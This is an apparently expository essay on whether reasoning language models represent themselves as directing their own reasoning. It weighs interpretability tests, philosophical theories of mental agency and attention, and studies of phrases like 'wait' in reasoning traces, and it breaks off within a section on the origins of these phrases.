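# Whether reasoning models represent themselves as directing their own reasoning

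## The question and the tests that could answer it

A reasoning model is a language model that its developers have trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write out long reasoning before it answers. The text it writes on the way is its reasoning trace, also called its chain of thought. Traces contain many remarks in which the model seems to comment on its own work. An invented one, for the sum 48 + 27, might run:

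> Let me focus on the units first. 8 + 7 is 15, so I write 5 and carry 1. Then 4 + 2 is 6, which gives 65. Wait, I left out the carried 1, so it is 75. I should reconsider whether columns are the best way to do this. 50 + 27 is 77, take away 2, and that is 75 again.

Self-directing phrases are words in a reasoning trace, such as "let me focus on", "wait" and "I should reconsider", that seem to steer or assess the model's own thinking rather than carry out part of a calculation. When a person says them while doing a sum, we assume that she has noticed a mistake and knows that she is correcting it. Whether anything similar is true of a language model is an open question. At one extreme, the model may have a self-model of thought control, meaning an internal representation of its own reasoning as something it is directing, which it uses to direct that reasoning. At the other, it may write "wait"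 only because it learned from text by people, who write the word when they catch a mistake.

Reading the trace more closely will not decide between them. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) points out that training data include demonstrations of introspection, so models can act like introspective agents whether or not they are. Altering the text and examining the model's internals give better evidence, though both require some technical setup.

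### How a trace comes about

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one, either the most likely or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. After "which gives 65", the model might give "Wait" a probability of 40% and "So" 35%. If the program picks "Wait", that word becomes part of the input, just as the user's question is. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes generated tokens as an external memory that the model uses for stepwise computation. "Carry 1" in the invented trace is clearly a note of this kind, but "Wait" is harder to classify.

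A model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer and each position in the text, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, which later positions can draw on. *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025), a paper against treating traces as thinking, argues that a person's "aha" marks a sudden change of internal state, whereas a model has no such state and its next pass differs from the last only by one extra token in the context. The paper is right that the text determines everything the model computes from it, but the activations could still hold something that an "aha" or a "wait" reflects. For example, the activations at "65" could already hold something that amounts to "this is off", make "Wait" more probable, and remain available at every later position. Experiments are needed to find out whether they do.

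Training does not settle the question either. In the usual recipe, as Kambhampati and colleagues describe it, a checker looks at the final answer, and training makes sequences that end in correct answers more likely. Training typically does not reward or penalize the reasoning trace directly, so nothing in the procedure requires "I should reconsider" to be true. The phrase may survive because traces that contain it tend to reach correct answers, or just because nothing in training removes it.

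One of the two main tools researchers use to look inside a model is the probe, a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from the model's activations. Researchers collect activations *h* at many positions, label each one (for example, "the last step contained an error" or "it did not"), and fit weights *w* and an offset *b* so that σ(*w·h* + *b*), a number between 0 and 1, predicts the label on new texts. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it.

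Steering means adding a chosen direction *d* to a model's activations *h* while it runs, to see how its behaviour changes. The new activations are *h*′ = *h* + α*d*, where α sets the strength of the push. A common way to get *d*, described in *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026), is to subtract the mean activations of one group of examples from those of another. For instance, *d* could be the mean for moments of backtracking, when the model abandons or rechecks a line of reasoning, minus the mean for moments when it carries on. If adding *d* produces more rechecks, the direction has a causal effect. Its meaning is still uncertain, since a direction that makes "wait" more likely could represent doubt or only the word "wait".

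### Four readings of the phrases

The self-model reading takes the phrases almost literally. A simpler explanation is a control signal without a self-model. A control signal is an internal state, such as confidence or expected length, that regulates reasoning whether or not the system represents itself as the regulator. A thermostat, for example, regulates a room's temperature without representing itself as doing so. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, found an internal confidence direction that also shifts the probability of backtracking, which makes it a plausible candidate for such a signal in language models.

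On the self-instruction reading, the phrases work as instructions that the model reads back and follows, whether or not they describe anything. *Neural Chain-of-Thought Search* (2026) reports that in small reasoning models, an opening "Wait" begins a step of reflection more than 90% of the time. This supports the reading only weakly, because whatever made "Wait" likely may also have made the reflection likely. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest a related reading, in which the trace is a learned addition to the prompt. A model may solve a task more often when certain extra text is added to the prompt, even if that text makes no sense to a human. "Wait" might then help because the model has learned to respond to it, largely regardless of its English meaning.

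According to the borrowed-language reading, self-directing phrases are human idioms learned from text, not reports of internal control. Some examples are hard to explain any other way. *Ring-Zero* (2026), a report on a trillion-parameter reasoning model, describes traces containing "brain fart" and "nailed it", and suggests that these phrases come from internet forums. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini to write a poem about elephants and describe how it wrote it. Gemini said it had read the poem aloud several times, which it had no means of doing. Models can evidently describe themselves fluently without reporting any real internal process, though this does not show that they always do so.

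Three interventions on the invented trace show where the readings part company.

| Reading | Bar "Wait" after the wrong 65 | Force "Wait" in after a correct 75 | Raise internal confidence just after "Wait", leaving the text alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-model of thought control | The carried 1 turns up anyway, in other words | A glance back at most | The recheck gets shorter or fails to come |
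| Control signal without a self-model | The same | The same | The same |
| Self-instruction | The wrong 65 tends to stand | A full recheck of a correct sum | The recheck comes anyway |
| Borrowed language | The answer comes out the same | The wording of a recheck, with no effect on the answer | No prediction, since the reading concerns only the words |

The top two rows are identical, which is the main difficulty of the subject. Editing the text or turning an internal signal up and down can show whether a phrase affects the reasoning, but not whether a system that regulates its reasoning also represents itself as doing so. Distinguishing the two requires a further prediction from the self-model reading, that somewhere in the activations around "Let me focus on the units" there is a state with roughly the content "I am turning this towards the units". Changing that state, while leaving the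 model's confidence and its grasp of the numbers alone, should change what the model works on.

The readings also combine more easily than a table suggests. A drop in confidence at "65" might make "Wait" probable, the model might have inherited the word from human writers, and writing it might make the following tokens more likely to be a recheck. This account draws on three of the readings and contains no self-model. Adding one would only require dropping the strict claim that the phrase reports no internal control. We can infer little about what a phrase does now from where it came from. People also pick up "let me focus" from other people, and some of them mean it. Training can similarly give a model's existing features a new use. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), another survey, concludes that directions for reasoning behaviours already exist in base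 models before any reasoning training, and that models learn when to activate them through reinforcement learning.

The phrases may also work differently from one another. In the invented trace, "wait" follows an actual mistake, while "let me focus" comes before anything has happened that would call for focus, so a finding about one may not apply to the other.

### Monitoring, control and self-attribution

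Psychologists use "metacognition" to mean a system's ability to assess and regulate its own cognition. In *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) describe it as a loop between monitoring, in which the system judges its uncertainty or progress, and control, in which it uses that judgement to plan, change strategy or allocate its effort differently. They also warn that the field has no agreed definition for language models, and that many papers use the term for any case in which a model revises its output. Monitoring does not always lead to control. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a model may represent how good its answer is without reliably acting on that information.

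For the sum, monitoring would mean registering that 65 is wrong, and control would mean going back for the carried 1. Self-attribution goes further, because the model would have to represent both the adding and the going back as its own doing. "I should reconsider" has the grammar of self-attribution, which makes it tempting to infer that the model is attributing the reasoning to itself.

Research on humans and animals gives good reason to keep these apart. *Supra-personal cognitive control and metacognition* (Shea, Boldt and colleagues, 2014) argues that only some cognitive control uses a representation of a cognitive process, and that such a representation can be very simple. In its example, the average firing rate of a group of visual neurons represents the length of a line, while the spread of the rates indicates how closely the neurons agree, and so how reliable the estimate is. If the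 brain uses the spread to decide how much weight to give the estimate, it is using information about its own processing without representing a self. The paper also cites experiments in which people slow down after errors they do not know they have made.

Proust (2019), in *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition*, calls this kind of regulation procedural: an agent monitors and controls its thinking without representing its mental states as mental states. The cues can be as simple as how long an answer takes to come, or how many alternatives a question brings up. Proust describes an experiment in which children of about three and a half learned pairs of animals and objects and then had to recall them. Their stated confidence was no higher for pairs they remembered than for pairs they did not. Yet they looked longer at the smileys that stood for high confidence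 when they had remembered correctly, so they had a usable signal that they could not report. A language model could similarly regulate its thinking using some measure of how evenly its next-token probabilities are spread, without representing a regulator.

Self-attribution therefore needs separate evidence. Comșa and Shanahan cite the philosophers François Kammerer and Keith Frankish, who define introspection as a process by which a system represents its own current mental states in a way that lets it use the information to control its behaviour as it goes. That comes close to a self-model of thought control, but a system could track its own states and respond to them, as a sailor responds to the weather, without representing them as anything it directs. Representing oneself as directing one's mental states is central to the theories of the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who in *M-Autonomy*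 (2015) separates having a mental ability from knowing that one has it, and of the neuroscientist Michael Graziano, who holds that the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention.

A system might represent itself as directing its thoughts without experiencing anything, so whether such self-representation involves consciousness is a separate question. Researchers who test for self-representation in language models, including Lindsey, Comșa and Shanahan, leave that question aside.

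### Five tests for a self-model

Machine learning researchers often call any activation a "representation", which makes representations far too easy to find. Philosophers use stricter criteria. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, sets three for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property: it carries information about the property, the system uses that information in its task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four conditions that are together sufficient: the state carries the information, the system can exploit it, exploiting it enables robust behaviour, and the state plays a part in the mechanism that produces the behaviour. Yetman does not include the possibility of error. Three of the five tests below are Harding's criteria. The other two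 concern what the state is about, and they are harder for a self-model.

The presence test is whether an internal state carries information about the model's directing of its own reasoning. Yetman defines "carries information" as mutual information, *I*(*R*, *z*) = *H*(*R*) − *H*(*R*|*z*), where *R* is the internal state, *z* is the thing in question and *H* is entropy, the average surprise in observing a variable. The condition holds if this quantity is above zero, meaning that knowing *z* makes *R* less surprising. This is easy to meet. In Yetman's example, a map of Toronto carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it. Probes are the natural tool for this test, but they typically fail by picking up the next word instead. A probe that seems to detect "about to recheck" just before "Wait" may only be detecting that "Wait" comes next. Cases where the model rechecks without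 a self-directing phrase, or uses such a phrase without rechecking, provide better evidence.

A state passes the use test only if changing it changes the reasoning in a way that fits what the state is supposed to represent. If a direction stands for "I am turning to the units", adding it should move the work to the units. The direction fails the test if adding it only makes the trace longer or the answer worse. Steering experiments and experiments that remove information from the activations are relevant here, but they need a comparison with random directions, because a large enough change in any direction will disrupt a calculation. Instructions to think about something are a milder intervention of the same kind. Studies that delete or insert phrases help indirectly, by showing how much of the effect comes from the written words and how much is left for a hidden state to explain.

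Researchers disagree about whether to count self-reports that a model bases on its own written output. Lindsey requires that a model's knowledge of its own state reach its report by an internal path, and rules out cases where the model could have inferred the state from its output. Comșa and Shanahan accept such cases. In their example, a Gemini model judged whether its sampling temperature, the setting for how random its choices are, was high or low by looking at a sentence it had just written. Applied to reasoning, their view would allow a self-model that is partly in the trace, where the model writes down what it is doing and then reads it back. Such a self-model might be useful and accurate, but it would not be a self-model of thought control as defined here, which has to be internal, and from outside it would look a lot like self-instruction.

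The process test checks whether a state represents the reasoning or only the problem. For example, "this sum has an awkward carry in it" describes 48 + 27, while "my adding has gone wrong" describes what the system did with it. Confidence is hard to classify because it responds to both. Comparing runs with and without a slip on the same problem is not enough, because the texts also differ and the state may represent only "there is an error in this text". One better design is to have the model copy out the same sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about an unrelated word, so that the text stays constant while the instructed thought varies. Another is to look for cases in which activations show a settled answer while the trace still expresses doubt. Signals of how much reasoning remains are also some evidence, but harder problems take longer, so these signals could reflect the problem's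 difficulty.

A state that passes all three tests might still represent reasoners in general. A model trained on human text has learned to predict many people working through sums, and representing that "the writer has just noticed a slip" helps it continue a student's homework. The ownership test is therefore meant to establish whether the state is about this system in particular. A state fails if it responds in the same way to a student's pasted solution and to the model's own trace. The test needs identical text with different sources, and *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes such a comparison for chat messages. In 13 of 25 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), the activations distinguished a message in the model's own role from the same message in another role, and seven of the 13 could also report which messages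 were theirs. This is encouraging for the method but weaker evidence for a self-model, because the distinction depends on the role the conversation assigns, regardless of who wrote the words, and applies to messages already in the conversation. A model would have to represent much more than this to represent itself as directing reasoning in progress.

A state passes the error test if it can misrepresent the process while the process continues unaffected. If the state always matches the process, there is little reason to call it a model of the process rather than part of it. In the invented trace, the state would be wrong if the model represented itself as working on the units while its activations were processing the tens. It would also be wrong if an experimenter triggered the recheck by steering and the model represented the recheck as its own decision. Someone who follows Yetman could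 drop this test and attribute a self-model based on the other four, but it would then be very hard to distinguish a self-model from a control signal that happens to track the model's own reasoning. The error test is compatible with the use test, because a state can guide the process and still be wrong about it, just as a walker can navigate by an old map that shows a bridge that is gone.

Questioning the model while steering it is the most direct way to look for such errors, but the model can report a thought correctly without having noticed it. Lindsey imagines stimulating whatever makes a model say "love" and then asking what it is thinking about. The model begins "I am thinking about", and the stimulation makes the next word "love". The report is true and depends on the internal state, but the model did not register that it was having a thought about love before it produced the word. To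 exclude such cases, Lindsey requires a metacognitive representation, an internal record of the thought as a thought, made before or during the report. One way to look for it is to ask whether the model notices anything unusual, because stimulating "love" cannot by itself produce the answer "yes". Lindsey grants that this evidence is indirect.

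## Arguments from theory for and against a self-model of thought control

Metzinger and Graziano offer accounts of how people represent themselves as directing their own thinking. Neither started from language models, but their accounts give some idea of what to look for in one. Researchers have tried out Graziano's account in artificial networks.

### Metzinger's epistemic agent model

An epistemic agent model is a system's representation of itself as seeking and controlling its own knowledge. In *The Problem of Mental Action*, Metzinger divides any representation of agency into a self that exerts control, a goal, and a relation directed from the self to the goal. If a system is adding 48 and 27, the goal might be to know the units digit, and the relation would be the system's working towards knowing it. A state with the content "the units digit is still missing" represents the goal but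 not the self or the relation. It could still regulate the calculation as a control signal without being a self-model.

This account distinguishes two kinds of mental action. Attentional agency is the ability to control what one attends to, and cognitive agency is the ability to control deliberate, goal-related thought, such as mental arithmetic. "Let me focus on the units" sounds like attentional agency, and "I should reconsider" sounds like cognitive agency. In *M-Autonomy*, Metzinger argues that an animal can control its attention without being able to reason, but nobody can follow an argument without controlling their attention. Attentional agency also develops earlier in people. That order may not carry over to language models, which learn to write out arguments without an earlier stage of learning where to direct their attention.

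In *The myth of cognitive agency* (2013), Metzinger considers the power of veto the most important part of mental autonomy. He defines a person as mentally autonomous if she could stop any of her ongoing conscious mental processes and knows that she could. A reasoning model that drops a line of reasoning halfway seems able to stop, but doing so is not evidence that it knows it can.

Metzinger thinks that people do most of their thinking without an epistemic agent model. When the mind wanders, the model collapses, and the person cannot stop the train of thought because she has not noticed it. The thinking continues, and it may be intelligent and useful, as when someone plans the next day without meaning to. He claims that people lack mental autonomy for about two thirds of their conscious lives, but his own figures give a little over half. He counts 576 minutes as autonomous out of roughly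 1,207 conscious minutes in a day, including dreams. He calls the estimate conservative because it leaves out illness and intoxication. Even at half, a great deal of competent human thought has no self-model directing it, so competent reasoning in a machine is weak evidence that the machine has such a model.

He also warns against confusing the content of a thought with the process that produces it. For example, someone can drift into a daydream about concentrating hard. Similarly, a reasoning trace could include "let me focus" without anything in the model doing any focusing.

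Metzinger leaves open whether the epistemic agent model makes control possible, appears only after unconscious processes have started the action, or is a by-product with no function. A by-product would fail the use test from the previous section, because changing it would not change the reasoning. He defines the model as conscious but treats mental autonomy as a functional property that a machine could have in principle.

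### Attention schema theory

Graziano and Webb (2015), in *The attention schema theory*, propose that the brain keeps a model of its own attention, the attention schema, and uses it to control what it attends to. They compare it to the body schema, the brain's rough model of where the limbs are. If the body schema has the arm in the wrong place, the person reaches wrongly. If the arm is numb and out of sight, she can still move it, but she overshoots or cannot hold it steady. In the case of attention, when someone looks at an apple, her brain represents the apple, herself, and a link between the two. The link represents attention only roughly, leaving out the competition between nerve signals that attention consists of, because the brain does not need those details.

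The theory predicts that without the schema, attention would still work but the brain would control it less well. If a reasoning model had something similar, removing it should make the model worse at staying on the units but still able to add them. The schema need not produce any statement in the trace, such as "let me focus", since *Illusionism Big and Small* explains that the schema is not an explicit or deliberate thought.

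In a language model, "attention" is a mechanism that lets the computation at one position in the text draw more on some earlier positions than on others. Researchers disagree about how closely this resembles human attention. In *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024) argue that the difference does not matter much here. They reason that both kinds of attention give some information more influence on behaviour, so a system that can predict which information is selected can better predict the behaviour.

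The tests so far use small networks. Wilterson and Graziano (2021), in *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent*, gave an agent a ready-made schema for controlling a window of visual attention, and found that the agent learned less well if they removed the schema before training. Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024), in *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*, then asked whether an agent would develop a schema by itself. Their agent had to follow a ball falling through a grid of random black pixels and catch it with a paddle. It could see without noise only inside a small window that it could move. It could also see and move a black square that had no effect on the game.

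The agent learned to use the square to keep track of the window. A separately trained network could locate the window from the square alone 61% of the time, compared with 40% when the square moved at random and 1.6% by chance. The 40% is well above chance because the square and the window start in the same place and move down together. Randomizing the square's movements cut the agent's average tracking score from 3.74 out of 4 to 0.93. The square did not copy the window's position exactly, but an agent with an exact copy did no better. The square was most useful when noise was moderate. When every pixel outside the window was black, the window stood out and the agent hardly needed the square.

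This is the best evidence that learning can produce an attention schema without anyone building one in, although the researchers supplied a square of the right size and started it in the right place. It is less clear that the result favours a self-model over self-instruction. The agent moved the square at one step and saw it at the next, much as a reasoning model writes a word and reads it back. Piefke and colleagues had also removed the store of past frames that the earlier agent used, so the square was the obvious place to store information for later steps.

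Farrell and colleagues found a different benefit, which was specific to tasks involving another agent's attention. They trained networks to tell pictures apart and trained some of them to predict their own attention as well, giving them an attention schema. The networks with a schema were better at telling another network's real attention patterns from scrambled ones, and their own patterns were easier for other networks to judge. Pairs with schemas also did better at painting a scene together. If learning to model oneself helps with modelling others, the two abilities may share much of the same mechanism. That would make the ownership test harder to pass, because a state that tracks the model's own reasoning might track anyone else's just as well.

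Engineers have also built such controllers into transformers, the type of network behind most language models. *Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)* (2025) reports that adding one improved performance across several datasets. As in most of these experiments, the designers added the schema themselves. The question for a reasoning model is whether ordinary training would produce a schema without one being designed in.

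### Would training produce a self-model?

The argument for a self-model is that training should push a reasoning model towards representing its own reasoning. Training rewards traces that end in correct answers, and a trace is more likely to end in one if the model rechecks the right steps, gives up on hopeless approaches and stops in time. A model can do these things better if it represents the reasoning it is regulating.

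The third step often rests on a theorem from cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) consider a system in some state *s* and a regulator that responds with an action *r*. The state and action together determine an outcome *z* = ψ(*r*, *s*). They call regulation successful when the outcomes vary as little as possible, as measured by the entropy *H*(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log *p*(*z*). According to the theorem, the simplest regulator that achieves this minimum follows a mapping *r* = *h*(*s*) from states to actions.

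To prove this, suppose that in some state the regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to outcome *z*₁ and sometimes one that leads to a different outcome *z*₂. Shifting probability towards whichever outcome is already more common overall always lowers the entropy, so the regulator was not optimal. In each state, then, all of an optimal regulator's possible actions lead to the same outcome, and we can keep one and drop the rest. This leaves a single action for each state, which gives the mapping *h*.

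In the theorem, "model" means only this mapping from states to actions. Suppose a system that adds numbers gets one sum in ten wrong, and that rechecking always corrects an error and never spoils a correct sum. If the system never rechecks, 90% of its answers are right and *H*(*Z*) is about 0.47 bits. If it rechecks exactly when it has made an error, every answer is right and *H*(*Z*) is zero. But *H*(*Z*) is also zero if it rechecks every sum, and "always recheck" is also a mapping from states to actions. By this definition, a system can contain a model of its own adding even if it cannot tell an error from a correct sum. Success in the theorem means only that outcomes do not vary, so a system that got every answer wrong would do equally well.

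*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* raises a related objection. The proof shows that an optimal regulator behaves like one that first works out the state of the system and then acts on it, but not that it works out the state internally. Metzinger also cautions that the theorem does not require the controller to contain an explicit model as a separate part. Furthermore, the theorem covers only regulators that are as good and as simple as possible, and a trained language model is neither.

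A thermostat only compares the room's temperature with a setting and switches the heating on or off, so it looks like a counterexample to the claim that regulation needs a model. A commenter on *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* points out that the thermostat measures the outcome it controls rather than the disturbance that causes it, and concludes that the theorem doesn't cover thermostats or any other control system. Conant and Ashby discuss regulation by error, which they call primitive and inferior because the regulator can respond only after an error has occurred. Other regulators can respond earlier. In their example, a centre in a cow's brain produces heat when its blood cools, but ordinarily the cow's skin senses cold air and its body responds before the blood has cooled.

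In the invented trace, something like a thermostat could produce the "wait", which responds to an error already on the page. "Let me focus on the units first" anticipates trouble, so it is more like the cow's skin. Yet it may be a response to the sum rather than to how the model tends to reason. Even if the good regulator argument worked, we could not use it to determine whether the model represents the sum or its own reasoning tendencies.

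*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* also works out conditions under which a regulator must keep an internal model. The regulator has to make optimal decisions. It has to receive information in stages, so that it must store some until it acts, and it has to have a reason to store as little as possible. Later information must also be able to change the task in enough ways that any difference in the regulator's beliefs about the system could change which action is best. Under these conditions, the regulator must store exactly its probabilities for the states of the system, given what it has seen, because storing less would lead to bad decisions and storing more would waste space.

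A reasoning model meets some of these conditions. Information arrives in stages, and a later step can depend on almost anything in an earlier one. The case is weakest on storage, because for many purposes the trace may already contain the state that control needs. If the model has written "carry 1", it need not remember separately that it is carrying 1. If it has written "let me try columns", the trace records its approach. Piefke and colleagues found the same pattern on a smaller scale. Their agent gained most from the square when it could not tell from the grid alone where its window was.

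This objection has limits, because the trace does not record everything about the reasoning. It may not show how close the model came to writing something else, or whether it has already settled on an answer. If ordinary training does produce an internal self-model, it is most likely to track things like these, which matter for control and are hard to recover from the text. Newer designs may also increase the pressure to compress earlier text into an internal state. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (Ho, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) notes that recent models replace full attention in most layers with variants that need less computation, some of which cover only recent tokens. But a compressed state could still consist mostly of information about the problem, with very little about the model solving it.

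### The case for borrowed language

A simpler explanation for the phrases is pretraining, the stage before any reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. In much of that text people write in the first person, and in some of it they work through problems. A model that predicts such text well will write "wait" and "let me think" in plausible places, whether or not it has a self-model.

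Murray Shanahan proposes understanding language models as playing roles. On this view, a model that writes "I realized my mistake" is producing what a certain kind of character would say, and the "I" refers to that character. Comșa and Shanahan apply this view to the Gemini model that described reading its poem aloud. They find it far more plausible that the model was mimicking human self-reports than that any relevant internal state caused the description, though they add that a model able to simulate introspection may also introspect to some extent.

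Some kinds of role play also require more of a model than others. A model can play someone reading a poem aloud just by saying that it is doing so. To play someone who catches mistakes, it has to write "wait" after the mistakes, and it can do that reliably only if something in it registers them. Imitating self-correction well therefore requires some monitoring, though perhaps only of whether the text contains an error. Writing "Let me focus" convincingly requires much less, because the phrase fits almost anywhere.

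Kambhampati and colleagues offer the most thorough criticism of reading traces as thinking. They suggest that human-sounding traces may imitate cultural routines in the training data, and they cite experiments in which the content of a trace hardly seems to matter. In one set, their group trained small transformers to find paths through mazes. The training examples included a record of the steps taken by A*, a standard search algorithm, so the researchers could check whether a model's steps were valid. They then trained other models on records swapped between mazes, so that the steps had nothing to do with the maze being solved. Accuracy was high whether all the records were correct or all were swapped, and dipped only when the two were mixed. Reinforcement learning improved the answers of models trained on swapped records, but their steps remained almost entirely invalid.

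They found a similar result in language models they had fine-tuned to answer questions. Models trained on wrong intermediate steps with correct answers did better than models trained on correct steps. Trace length can also be misleading. A transformer trained on complicated mazes often wrote extremely long traces for a space with no walls, where the search algorithm would have needed hardly any work. It is hard to see how a system that does this could be tracking its own progress well.

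These results undermine the assumption that a trace helps because its steps make sense. They bear less directly on self-directing phrases. The maze records list a search algorithm's operations and contain no "wait" or "let me focus". The maze models are also far smaller and more specialized than a reasoning model, and had to imitate one fixed format. Kambhampati and colleagues limit their claim to whether users can interpret traces, and explicitly leave room for research on how the tokens help the model. A phrase could mislead a reader about what the model is doing and still help control it.

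Pretraining explains where the phrases came from. But borrowed language is a complete explanation only if the phrases neither reflect nor affect how the model regulates its reasoning, and their origin in pretraining is not enough to show that.

### Is "let me focus" a description?

Some of these phrases may be closer to instructions or commitments than to descriptions, which would make them neither true nor false. A speaker who says "Let me focus on the units" and then adds the tens has failed to do what she told herself to do, but she has not said anything false. If she had said "I am working on the units" while adding the tens, that would have been false.

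Whether such a phrase is apt therefore depends on what follows it. Metzinger's notion of a second-order mental action fits well here. Such an action is aimed at another piece of one's own thinking and succeeds if it influences that thinking. "Let me focus on the units" would be apt if the model might have worked on something else and the phrase, or the state behind it, turned the work to the units. It would be inapt if the next line dealt with the tens. It would make no difference if the model was going to start with the units anyway, which is quite likely in a two-digit sum.

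If a model writes "let me check the units" and then checks them because it reads those words back, the phrase works as a self-instruction, and the same words from a user might have had the same effect.

Ho and colleagues built a system in which a model's statement about what it is focusing on immediately limits what it can read. They split a long document into numbered chunks and asked language models to state, in tags within their answers, whether they needed the whole document, particular chunks or only their own recent output. The software running the model then hides the rest of the document. When the model writes that it is focusing on chunk 7, it can read only that chunk, the question, the instructions and its own answer so far. With Google's Gemma-4-31B, a step in focus mode covered about 11% of the tokens that an ordinary step would, and average accuracy across 15 tasks fell only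 from 86.5% to 85.1%.

The researchers also ran the models with the same tags but without hiding any text. Gemma's accuracy was 87.0%, and the models had the whole document available at every step, regardless of the tags. Similarly, when a model writes "let me focus" in an ordinary reasoning trace, no software enforces it. The model might still draw less on the other chunks after writing a tag, but the researchers measured how much text was available to the model, not how much weight the model gave it. In early trials, the models did not follow the protocol inside their thinking traces, so all the reported results come from models with thinking switched off.

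Kambhampati and colleagues exempt tool calls, the requests a model makes to outside software, from their criticism because these must have a meaning outside the model. By that standard, a focus tag has a meaning even if the same word in a trace does not. But a model could use the tags without a self-model, by learning that writing a certain tag makes the relevant text easier to use. Using the tags also does not guarantee that a model judges accurately what it knows. In one case, Gemma hid the whole document from itself and then labelled all 50 hotel reviews in it, though it could see only the ends of two of them. It later relabelled them with the text in view, but still got the final answer wrong.

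Relatively few phrases in a model's reasoning describe a hidden process, as "I just realized" and "I'm not sure" seem to. "Wait" is an interjection, appropriate when there is something to catch. "I should reconsider" expresses a judgement, which is sound if there is good reason to reconsider, whatever is happening inside the model. "I left out the carried 1" is a true description of something anyone can see on the page. The borrowed-language claim that a phrase reports nothing applies most clearly to phrases that seem to describe a hidden process, since it is no objection to phrases like "Wait" and "I should reconsider" that were never reports.

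### Wrong descriptions and real self-models

If a model's descriptions of its own reasoning were mostly wrong, that would not by itself show that it has no self-model, because people describe their own thinking wrongly too. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed evidence that people often cannot say what influenced their judgements and give plausible explanations instead. In one of their studies, shoppers chose between identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right. When asked why, they talked about the quality of the stockings, and nobody mentioned the position. Psychologists use the term confabulation for a false account of oneself given without any intention to deceive.

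The shoppers were wrong about why they chose, but they still represented themselves as choosing. On one view of introspection, which Comșa and Shanahan find well suited to language models, people understand their own minds partly by applying to themselves the theory they use to understand others. The shoppers knew that people usually choose stockings for their quality, and assumed that they had too. A language model has learned a great deal about how people reason, and could apply it to itself in the same way. It might then have a self-model that is based almost entirely on what it learned about people, and use it even though many of the details are wrong.

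Metzinger gives a case closer to a reasoning trace. Someone meditating reports, "I have just realized that I was daydreaming and redirected my attention". According to Metzinger, her self-model may have shifted by itself, and she then described the shift as her own act. Her report would be right that something in her self-model had changed but wrong about the cause. Attention schema theory leads us to expect such errors, since a schema is a simplified sketch that leaves out the mechanism.

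The comparison with people has limits. The shoppers explained a choice they had already made, which is more like Gemini's account of its poem than like a "wait" in the middle of a sum. We also have other reasons to think that people represent themselves, whereas whether language models do is the question here. Because people confabulate, false reports don't show that a model lacks a self-model. But confabulation also shows that a fluent, sincere account can easily come from general knowledge about people, so an accurate-sounding "I realized my mistake" is not much evidence for a self-model either.

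## Self-directing phrases in reasoning traces and their origins

Researchers have studied "wait" more than any other self-directing phrase, and models that use it tend to use it often. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, counted it in mathematical traces from 120 models and training checkpoints. Qwen3-8B wrote it 3.93 times per thousand tokens, or about twenty times in a 5,000-token trace. In the open model OLMo-3, roughly nine in ten uses of "wait" opened a sentence. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that "wait" and "alternatively" often mark places where a model reconsiders what it has written.

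*SRPO* (2025) sorts self-directing phrases into rechecking ("double check"), hesitating ("maybe") and exploring ("another way"), and reports that reflection gradually became more frequent during reinforcement learning. It concludes that the model developed an ability to verify its own work. But the increase could also mean that training made an existing habit more common.

### The "aha moment"

The Chinese company DeepSeek made these phrases famous with its January 2025 report *DeepSeek-R1*. The report describes R1-Zero, which the company made by applying reinforcement learning directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model, which has only been pretrained. The reward depended on whether the final answer was right and whether the output followed a set format. Partway through training, the model was solving √(a − √(a + x)) = x when it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here"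 and started over. DeepSeek presented this as the model learning to rethink, but the printed excerpt shows no new insight, since the second attempt squares both sides just as the first did.

DeepSeek also counted reflective words, including "wait", "but", "mistake" and "check", and found five to seven times as many as at the start of training. If these are raw counts, longer traces could explain the whole rise. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) found that R1-Zero's answers to maths problems were about eight times as long as the base model's. The use of "wait" rose more suddenly. It was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. At step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length, which made responses much longer and gave the model more room to reconsider its reasoning.

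Liu and colleagues then checked whether the phrases first appeared with reinforcement learning. Other researchers had already noticed that the base models used in replications of R1-Zero wrote reflective phrases before any reinforcement learning, but nobody had tested the base model DeepSeek used. Liu and colleagues gave it 500 maths problems, and it wrote "Aha!" in one answer and "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking" in another. The "awkward silence" must have come from the training text, since there are no silences when a model generates an answer. Common phrases also differed between model families. Llama models often wrote "think again", while "re-evaluate" was common in Qwen2.5 models and absent from DeepSeek's. The researchers suspect that differences in pretraining data explain this.

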